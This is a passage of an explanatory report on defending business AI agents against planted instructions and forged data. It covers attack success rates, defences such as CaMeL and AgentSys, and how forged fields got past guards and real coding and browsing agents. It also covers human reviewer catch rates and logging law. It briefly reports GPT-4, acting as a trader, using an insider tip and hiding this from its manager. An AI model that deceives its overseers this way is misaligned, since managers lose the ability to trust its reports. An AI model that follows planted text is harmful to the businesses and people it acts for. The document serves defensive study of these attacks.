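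This training has made known attacks much less successful. AgentDojo is a public benchmark of simulated office tasks such as email, banking and travel booking. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted instructions in this benchmark succeeded 30.7% of the time against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.2% with GPT-5.2. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different sets of attacks, and newer models may have trained on text like AgentDojo's.

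Developers' own tests still find some successes:

| Model and date | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Instructions in retrieved content | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Instructions in retrieved content | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
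| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no safeguards, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same, after 200 attempts | 78.6% |

The GPT-6 Sol figure is based on the 97.13% robustness that OpenAI reported, according to Cross's (2026) *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The model scored 99.99% against direct attacks. The GPT-5.6 figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the Opus 5 figures from The Decoder and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat. Anthropic has since released newer models.

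The setting and the number of attempts matter as much as the model. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. On the graphical interface, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. That chance would have been close to 100% if every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

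These rates estimate the loss formula's f for planted instructions, and TechRepublic points out that they are not the odds of a real breach. They also don't cover false evidence, so a model could resist every attack in the table and still order chairs from Birch because of the false rebate.

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder. In November 2026, *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades.

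### Fixing the plan before reading

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) on the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool a model. Their design limits what the fooled model can do. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to pay Alder's latest invoice:

1. A planning model reads the accountant's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay.
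2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email with the invoice.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and the account number.
4. The software labels both values with their source, an outside email, and passes the label on to anything it calculates from them.
5. Before the payment, the software compares the labels with a written policy. If the policy accepts account numbers only from the company's supplier register, the software refuses to pay into an account named in an email.

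An order in the email to forward the customer list fails because the model that reads the email can't send anything and the program has no forwarding step. But if the email contains a fraudster's account number, only the label and the policy stop the payment. The first three steps don't help because the plan calls for an account number from the email.

*SPA* (2026), a later plan-first design for agents that keep working across several requests, draws the same distinction. It also notes that the planner reads the tools' descriptions, so a malicious description can bias the plan before the agent fetches any content.

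Labels can also miss cases where untrusted text affects a value without being copied into it. Suppose the program pays an invoice today if it is marked urgent in the email, and next month if it isn't. The payment date contains no text from the email but still depends on it. CaMeL's strict mode tracks this kind of dependence too, which makes it safer but more restrictive.

In Wen and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 30.0% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with 63.5% without the defence. It also used about seven times as many tokens. Task completion also fell with a better model, from 86.5% to 36.5% when Choi and colleagues tested strict mode with GPT-5.2.

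This is partly because an agent often can't plan a task before reading something. If a manager asks it to do whatever a colleague's email requests, it can't know the steps until it reads the email. Both research teams also ran CaMeL in their own set-ups. Choi and colleagues extended its policies to cover the final answer to the user, which may have blocked some harmless tasks. Wen and colleagues were comparing it with a design of their own.

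### Isolating what subtasks read

That design, AgentSys, lets the agent change its plan but keeps raw text away from the model that makes the main decisions. An ordinary agent adds every tool's reply to its working memory and rereads all of it before each decision, which Wen and colleagues found gives early attacks more chances to succeed. In tasks with four tool calls, text planted in the first reply succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the second reply and 0% for the fourth.

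Before the main agent in AgentSys calls a tool, it specifies which fields should be returned, for example an amount as a number and a due date as text. A temporary worker agent, which has no access to the user's request or the main agent's memory, then reads the tool's reply and returns only those fields. If the worker tries to call another tool that could change something, a separate model checks the call against the user's request without access to the raw text. If that model rejects the call, another model removes from the text anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a limited number of times.

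Wen and colleagues compared the design with others on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Marking untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 59.9% | 35.2% |
| A guard (PIGuard) | 43.3% | 0.9% |
| Rules on each tool call (Progent) | 63.4% | 7.2% |
| A plan that may change under supervision (DRIFT) | 58.5% | 1.3% |
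| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |

AgentSys stopped nearly as many attacks as CaMeL without CaMeL's loss of usefulness, though it used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. It completed 0.8 percentage points more tasks than the undefended agent, but that difference is less than one of the 97 tasks, so it is not evidence of an improvement.

Isolation provided most of the security. Attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time with isolation alone, compared with 8.6% with the other checks but no isolation. But isolation alone also reduced the share of tasks completed to 56.1%, so the checks and retries helped the agent finish its work.

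The researchers then attacked AgentSys with text written to exploit the returned fields. When a model kept refining the attacks, their overall success rate rose to 2.1%, and in the banking tasks it rose from 2.8% to 6.9%. A text field can still carry an instruction to the main agent. Requiring a number instead would prevent this, but AgentSys only checks that the worker's reply is a well-formed data object, not that each field has the declared type. Enforcing the types in software would be an easy improvement, and limiting a field to a few permitted values would be better still.

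### One résumé, two kinds of planted text

Suppose an employer asks an agent to score applicants and save the results in a table. The score is

5 × years of experience + 20 for a required certificate

and the agent runs on a plan-first design with labels. One applicant has six years of experience and no certificate, which is worth 30 points. The applicant's résumé contains a hidden order to email the other applicants' files to an outside address, and a false claim to hold the certificate.

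The order in the résumé fails for the same reason as the one in the invoice email. The plan has no email step, and the model that reads the résumé has no email tool, so persuasive wording makes no difference.

The false certificate raises the score to 50, even though the reading model correctly extracts the claim from the résumé and the software correctly labels it as the applicant's. A policy could forbid values with this label from affecting the score, but then every applicant would score zero, because the years of experience also come from the résumé. The employer wants the score to depend on the résumé, so the design has to let applicants' claims affect it, including false ones.

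Schlichtkrull notes that CaMeL is not designed to stop attacks that don't affect the flow of data. The employer can still see from the label that 20 of the 50 points depend on an unconfirmed certificate, and the software can hold back an interview invitation until the issuing body confirms the certificate.

A hidden order to award top marks falls between these two cases. Here a formula calculates the score, so the order can't change it directly, but it could still cause the model reading the résumé to report a certificate that isn't listed there. If the model chose the score, the order could raise it directly, and the plan would look the same as for an honest applicant.

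### Text that imitates trusted fields

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described attacks that make a model mistake where a piece of text came from. A tool's reply usually mixes fields that the tool fills in, such as an email's sender, with fields that outsiders write, such as its body. If an attacker writes text in the body that looks like another record, the model may read it as a second email from a sender of the attacker's choice. This often works even when the imitation is inexact, although ordinary software would still parse the reply as one email.

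Let M be the model, I its instructions, T the trusted fields, U the untrusted text and a the planted text. Instruction injection succeeds when

M(I, T, U + a) ≈ M(I + a, T, U)

so that the model treats a as an instruction. The new attack, which the researchers call agent data injection, succeeds when

M(I, T, U + a) ≈ M(I, T + a, U)

and the model treats a as a trusted field. False résumé content needs neither mistake, because it stays in U and does its work there.

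The first tests used six models without an agent around them. Each model had to answer a question about structured records, such as who wrote a comment, or choose a button on a web page.

| Model | Forged records | Forged web buttons | Web buttons with random identifiers, if the attacker guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
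| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% | 100.0% |

The web percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they probably come from about 15 cases per model and are weak evidence of which model is safest.

Random identifiers are codes that software generates afresh each time to replace predictable labels such as "button 3". No forged web button worked on any model when the attacker didn't know the code. A correct guess made the attack at least as successful as before, so the codes must be long enough to resist guessing. Adding random codes to field names cut the success rate of forged records to 3% or less, even when the attacker knew the code.

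The team also tried removing punctuation that could imitate a record's structure. This stopped nearly all the forged records, but the share of ordinary questions about records answered correctly fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because the filter also damaged web addresses and file paths.

### Which defences failed

Choi and colleagues then added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on agents using GPT-5.2. Planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of trials under any of the defences. Forged data did far better:

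| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Only the model's own training | 49.1% |
| A guard on incoming text (Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
| A model that compares actions with the user's request (AlignmentCheck) | 45.4% |
| A plan fixed in advance (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL's two models, without label checks | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal label tracking | 23.1% |
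| Rules on each tool call (Progent) | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict label tracking | 0% |

The guard flagged 326 of 935 planted instructions and none of the forged data, which contains no commands. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, only with false data. It sent the other 14 to a person, but its explanation was correct for only one, so a reviewer who relied on it would have looked for the wrong problem in the other 13.

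Normal label tracking barely improved on no tracking because a programming error dropped the label when the second model extracted a value from a tool's reply. The researchers reported the error to CaMeL's developers. Even a sound design can fail because of an implementation error, so an operator should test whether the software keeps labels at every step. The strict version's result of zero out of 108 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

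Random codes let some attacks through but interfere less with ordinary tasks. Agents using them completed 83.3% of those tasks, close to the 86.5% completed by undefended agents. Most of the successful attacks added a fake item to a list, such as an invented transaction in an account history, and the agent included it in a total without checking whether its fields carried the right code. Ordinary software could reject such an item or calculate the total from the bank's own records.

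The attacks also worked on real products. A planted product review could make three browsing agents, including Claude in Chrome, click a purchase button as if it opened more reviews. ChatGPT Atlas resisted this attack because it uses random identifiers. Three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, accepted a stranger's comment as advice from a project's maintainer and accepted a forged record of a code review that had never taken place. The programming agents asked the user for approval first, but they used the forged information to explain the action, so the request looked reasonable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

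A business agent could make the same mistake with a manager's approval or the result of a sanctions check. A record of where text came from protects a decision only if software keeps that record outside the text the model reads, because a line naming the sender is easy to imitate. If a refund needs a manager's approval, the refund function should look up the approval in the system where managers give it and ignore the agent's account.

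### Separation for actions, corroboration for facts

Separating trusted instructions from untrusted text protects an agent's choice of action, but the facts behind that choice need corroboration. How much each safeguard helps depends on what the agent does. An agent that only reads résumés and returns a score has few actions to protect, so most of the remaining risk comes from false claims. An agent that can also send email and make payments needs separation first, because one planted instruction could do more harm than many inflated scores.

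The two also support each other, because a label identifies the author of a claim and the agent can then check that author's reliability. In Schlichtkrull's test of misleading documents, 19 models still accepted an average of 39% of the documents when given only a refutation, and 15% when given only a warning about the source. The model can still override either one, so for a licence or a bank account number, software should compare the values and stop the action if they don't match.

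## Caps on actions, human review and records

Separation and corroboration prevent many wrong decisions, but some planted text will still succeed. A company can further reduce the loss, L = e × f × (1 − c) × h, by capping what the agent may do, which lowers the harm h, and by raising the chance c that someone catches the error in time.

### A refund desk and a security centre compared

All the numbers in this comparison are invented.

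| | Refund ticket | Refund ticket with a €50 cap | Security alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of planted text, e | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Chance that it changes the decision, f | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that nobody catches the error, 1 − c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm, h | €200 | €50 | €5 million |
| **Expected loss, L** | **€0.03** | **€0.0075** | **€0.75** |

Planted text is a thousand times rarer in the alerts, but the expected loss per alert is 25 times the loss per uncapped ticket.

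A person must approve any refund above the €50 cap. This cuts the loss by three quarters if the reviewer rejects the false claims. The cap doesn't replace an identity check, since a stranger could still collect €50 from each of many accounts.

No such cap exists for the alerts, because the agent only closes an alert and the intruder then does the damage. The company can use a severity floor to keep the agent from closing the most serious alerts, or it can reduce h elsewhere, for example by letting each employee account open fewer customer files.

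### Why past losses are a poor guide

If the security centre handles 5,000 alerts a day, on these numbers it would miss one mistake about every 3.7 years. Its losses would average €1.4 million a year, yet it would have a 44% chance of losing nothing in three years. A support desk with 1,000 tickets a day would pay about 55 wrongful refunds a year, worth €11,000 in total, and could find some of them in its accounts.

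Exposure also rises once an attack works. Someone who finds a text that produces a refund can send it again with almost no effort, or post it for others. If e rises to 0.05, and f rises to 0.9 because attackers copy the text that worked, the loss per ticket rises from €0.03 to €4.50, or to about €1.13 with the cap.

Suppose 20 honest customers a day ask for more than €50, and a person paid €30 an hour spends three minutes on each request. Reviewing these requests costs €30 a day. The cap saves only €22.50 a day at the original rates but €3,375 a day during the attack, so it works like insurance. A limit on total daily refunds would also stop losses from growing with the number of attackers, but attackers could use up the limit and leave honest customers waiting for a person.

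Agents that share sources can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 trading agents each have a 30% chance of acting on a false report. If they react independently, about 300 will act, and the number will rarely fall outside 255 to 345. If they share a news feed, a model and instructions, perhaps all 1,000 will act or none will. The average is still 300, but a broker prepared for 300 bad trades may go out of business if it gets 1,000.

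A position cap on each account doesn't limit the total across accounts, so a broker also needs a combined limit on all orders that depend on the same unconfirmed report. Checks on individual agents can miss combined effects. Ren and colleagues describe simulated credit decisions in which every agent passed its own fairness check, but the agents together disadvantaged one group.

### How often reviewers catch a mistake

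The examples above assume people catch half the errors. Three experiments measured c more directly by showing people mistakes the researchers already knew about.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 security analysts each sort 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent, and Bono had made these wrong for two emails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a defect the automatic checks didn't reveal. In the third experiment, reported by the website Hyrax, Anthropic tested whether people would refuse an agent's dangerous commands.

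| Reviewers | Mistakes they caught |
|---|---|
| Security analysts who saw no AI verdict on a malicious email | 83% |
| Security analysts whom the AI told that the email was harmless | 54% |
| Programmers, first round | 28% |
| Programmers, second round | 51% |
| People approving an agent's commands | 14% |

In Bono's trial, the agent did more damage when it wrongly called a malicious email harmless, which is the mistake an intruder wants, than when it raised a false alarm. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of analysts agreed, but 48% of those without the agent made the same mistake, a difference that could be due to chance.

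Hiding the verdict leads analysts to raise more false alarms, though. Analysts who saw the verdict cleared 86% of the harmless emails, compared with 65% for analysts who didn't. With the invented alert numbers, and a person reviewing every alert, the expected loss would be €0.69 per alert if reviewers saw the verdict and €0.26 if they didn't. But reviewers who didn't see it would raise more than twice as many false alarms. A centre can limit the extra false alarms by hiding the verdict only for a sample of alerts.

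Analysts who reviewed emails the agent had called harmless caught 54% of the threats it had missed. Bono concludes that they gain little from this review because they usually agree with the agent, but that seems too strong. The review is more useful when the agent misses more threats, and planted text makes it miss more.

In 34 of the 43 cases where the programmers missed the hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents didn't.

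They readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail, and seeing a failure may have kept them alert for a while. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Reviewers also catch fewer dangerous commands as approval prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These rates don't show how many safe commands the reviewers or the classifier would have stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* uses the comparison to justify replacing most manual approvals. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone doesn't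 prove carelessness, because most of the prompts are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, however, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

Research on hiring has mostly tested biased advice, which resembles planted text in its effect because the reviewer receives a skewed recommendation with no obvious error. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five applicants for an interview, in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. Four applicants were equally qualified, two of them white and two from another group. The AI recommendations were simulated.

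For well-paid jobs, people without advice chose a white majority 49% of the time. When the AI favoured white applicants 74% of the time, a rate based on real models, people did so 75% of the time. When it recommended only white applicants, people followed it 90% of the time, and they followed the opposite bias about as closely. They corrected slightly for extreme bias but not for moderate bias. Even people who rated the advice as poor changed their choices under some conditions.

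The participants weren't professional recruiters, and following the AI never meant choosing a worse applicant. It never recommended the one unqualified applicant, and the other four were equally good. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a recruiter would have accepted the supermarket cashier whom Wirth's models recommended for a data science job.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, and others from one that ignored both. The researchers told participants which type of AI was advising them, and warned the first group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice.

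Money may explain part of this, because the professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the discriminatory model had predicted performance more accurately in the researchers' checks. A recruiter who spots hidden text in a résumé has no such reason to follow it. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a notice that tells reviewers to be careful.

Human review can also help. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a real recruitment platform, found that recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation made the outcomes fairer. None of these experiments tested support staff approving refunds.

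A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding cases with known errors to their queue. If they catch 50 of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The company should then show them the errors they missed. The programmers' catch rate rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their first results, though practice may have contributed. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clear guidance on when to override the AI.

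### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose a manager has to approve the order for Birch's chairs. The agent's summary gives a net price of €78 a chair, below Alder's €90, so a manager who reads only the summary has no reason to object. Three pieces of information would make the review useful.

The manager first needs the original page as Birch published it, with a link to the exact sentence about the rebate. The agent's extract isn't enough, because it may leave out the condition or the author that would have made the manager suspicious.

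The agent's reasons come second. They show the manager which claim to check, but they may not describe what caused the decision, so the manager should test them against the records. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader, used an insider tip and usually hid this from its manager.

Third, the manager needs to know what the agent would have decided without the rebate sentence. If it would have bought from Alder instead, the €18,000 order depends on one unconfirmed promise, and the manager knows to check that promise before paying.

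### Rerunning a case without the suspect item

To find that third piece of information, the company gives the agent the same case again, with the suspect item removed and everything else unchanged. The rerun must use recorded replies from the tools, so that it doesn't place a second order. The item's influence on a decision d is

P(d with all items) − P(d without the item)

and the company estimates both probabilities by running each version several times. If the agent chooses Birch in 18 of 20 runs with the rebate sentence and in one of 20 without it, the estimated influence is 85 percentage points.

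One rerun is not enough to tell whether removing an item changed a model's decision, because the decision can vary even when the input stays the same. Ren and colleagues describe a test with more than 4,700 runs in which leading models gave the same result on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. If a model repeats its decision 80% of the time, removing a harmless item will seem to change the decision in one rerun out of five. An investigator who removed 30 harmless items one at a time, with one run each, would get about six false leads.

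Removing a passage can also change the agent's decision for reasons unrelated to whether the passage is true. In Lu and Zhang's study, even neutral articles pushed forecasts upwards. Testing a third version of the case, with a neutral passage of similar length in place of the suspect one, helps to separate the effect of what the suspect passage says from the effect of having any extra text.

The method can miss planted text that appears in several copies. If five posts repeat the same false report of an arrest, the agent may still sell after the investigator removes any one of them. The investigator should therefore remove all items that make the same claim or come from the same author, along with any notes in the agent's memory that came from those items.

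An item that strongly influences a decision may still be true. A true report of an arrest, for example, should change a trading decision. The company can use the rerun to identify which item to corroborate. This is most useful for large decisions, where a few dozen extra model calls cost little compared with the possible loss.

### What trading records leave out

A decision can be rerun only if someone kept the original inputs. In their November 2026 survey of trading agents, Ren and colleagues checked whether published studies recorded five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to its purpose or authorisation, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded all five.

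Four came closest. Alpha Arena let models trade cryptocurrency with real money, and NextFund tracks the performance of agents that manage portfolios. FinAbstain makes financial forecasts and can refer a case to a person. In Authority-Inference Separation, the agent proposes a trade and ordinary software decides whether to authorise it.

| System | Inputs | Reasoning | Order linked to purpose | Version and settings | Human intervention |
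|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NextFund | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FinAbstain | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Authority-Inference Separation | No | No | Yes | Policy version | Yes |

The survey covers research, so a bank's private logs may be better than those in the survey. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, and the researchers call the results provisional.

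They illustrate the gap with an invented case. On day 1, an agent reads an altered headline about the chip maker Nvidia and saves the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders another 1,000 on day 5. A loss on day 9 starts a review. With the records that current studies keep, an auditor could see the orders and the agent's explanation, but not who approved the second order or that the saved belief connected both orders to the headline. The auditor also could not list every other decision that relied on the same belief.

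Outside records can reveal errors in the agent's own records. In the example, the agent believes it holds 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800 because the last order was only partly filled. None of the surveyed studies tested whether comparing the agent's records with outside ones would expose deliberately introduced errors.

Teams of agents are harder to investigate. On a general benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Investigating only after a loss would miss many attacks. Ren and colleagues report that the median loss from a successful attack in Na and colleagues' trading tests was zero.

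Authority-Inference Separation shows how a record can also limit damage. The software checks the agent's identity, mandate and approvals, then issues a code that is valid once, for that exact trade. It accepted none of 36 unauthorised attempts and all eight valid requests. An agent that traded directly accepted all 36, and one with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. This is evidence that the mechanism works, but there were too few cases to show much about how it would perform in a busy firm.

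The agent must not be able to edit its own records. Ren and colleagues propose that a second AI agent examine them with read-only access. It would use a model from a different family, so that the two agents are less likely to share weaknesses, and a person would approve its findings. They haven't tested the design. An obvious risk is that the auditing agent will also read the planted text, because complete records include it. Its findings should therefore cite particular records that a person can open.

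### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed duties for AI in hiring and credit, but they don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says they were delayed because the technical standards and official guidelines weren't ready.

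| Rule | Applies to | Date | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on people in the EU | Since May 2018 | Restricts such decisions and, where it allows them, generally gives people a right to human intervention |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 15 and 19 | High-risk uses, including recruitment and assessing a person's creditworthiness | From 2 December 2027 | Logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
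| UK supervisory statement SS1/23 | Models that inform banks' business decisions, including AI | Since May 2024, amended April 2026 | Management of model risk, with the most effort on the most important models |
| Canadian Guideline E-23 | Models at financial institutions, including AI | From May 2027 | Review in proportion to each model's risk |
| US Rule 17a-4, as amended | Electronic records of broker-dealers | Since January 2023 | Storage that prevents changes, or a trail that can restore the original |

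Article 15 of the AI Act, the provision most relevant to planted text, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their output by exploiting weaknesses, including through inputs designed to cause mistakes. It sets no maximum attack success rate. Article 15 seems to cover a hidden instruction in a résumé, but an ordinary lie about work experience is a harder case, because the system may process the lie exactly as its developer intended.

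Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The experiments on review suggest that being aware of this tendency won't be enough. For oversight to work, an employer would also have to give reviewers time and the original documents, and measure how many errors they catch.

The AI Act's logging rules require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a loan, since a false claim about income can stay hidden until the borrower stops paying. Financial law often requires longer storage, however. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading, as Ren and colleagues note, nor does it include ordinary refunds and contract review.

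Until December 2027, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law remains the main EU rule on automated decisions in hiring and lending. In the 2023 Schufa case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't count on avoiding the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, cites the case as linking fairness to human intervention.
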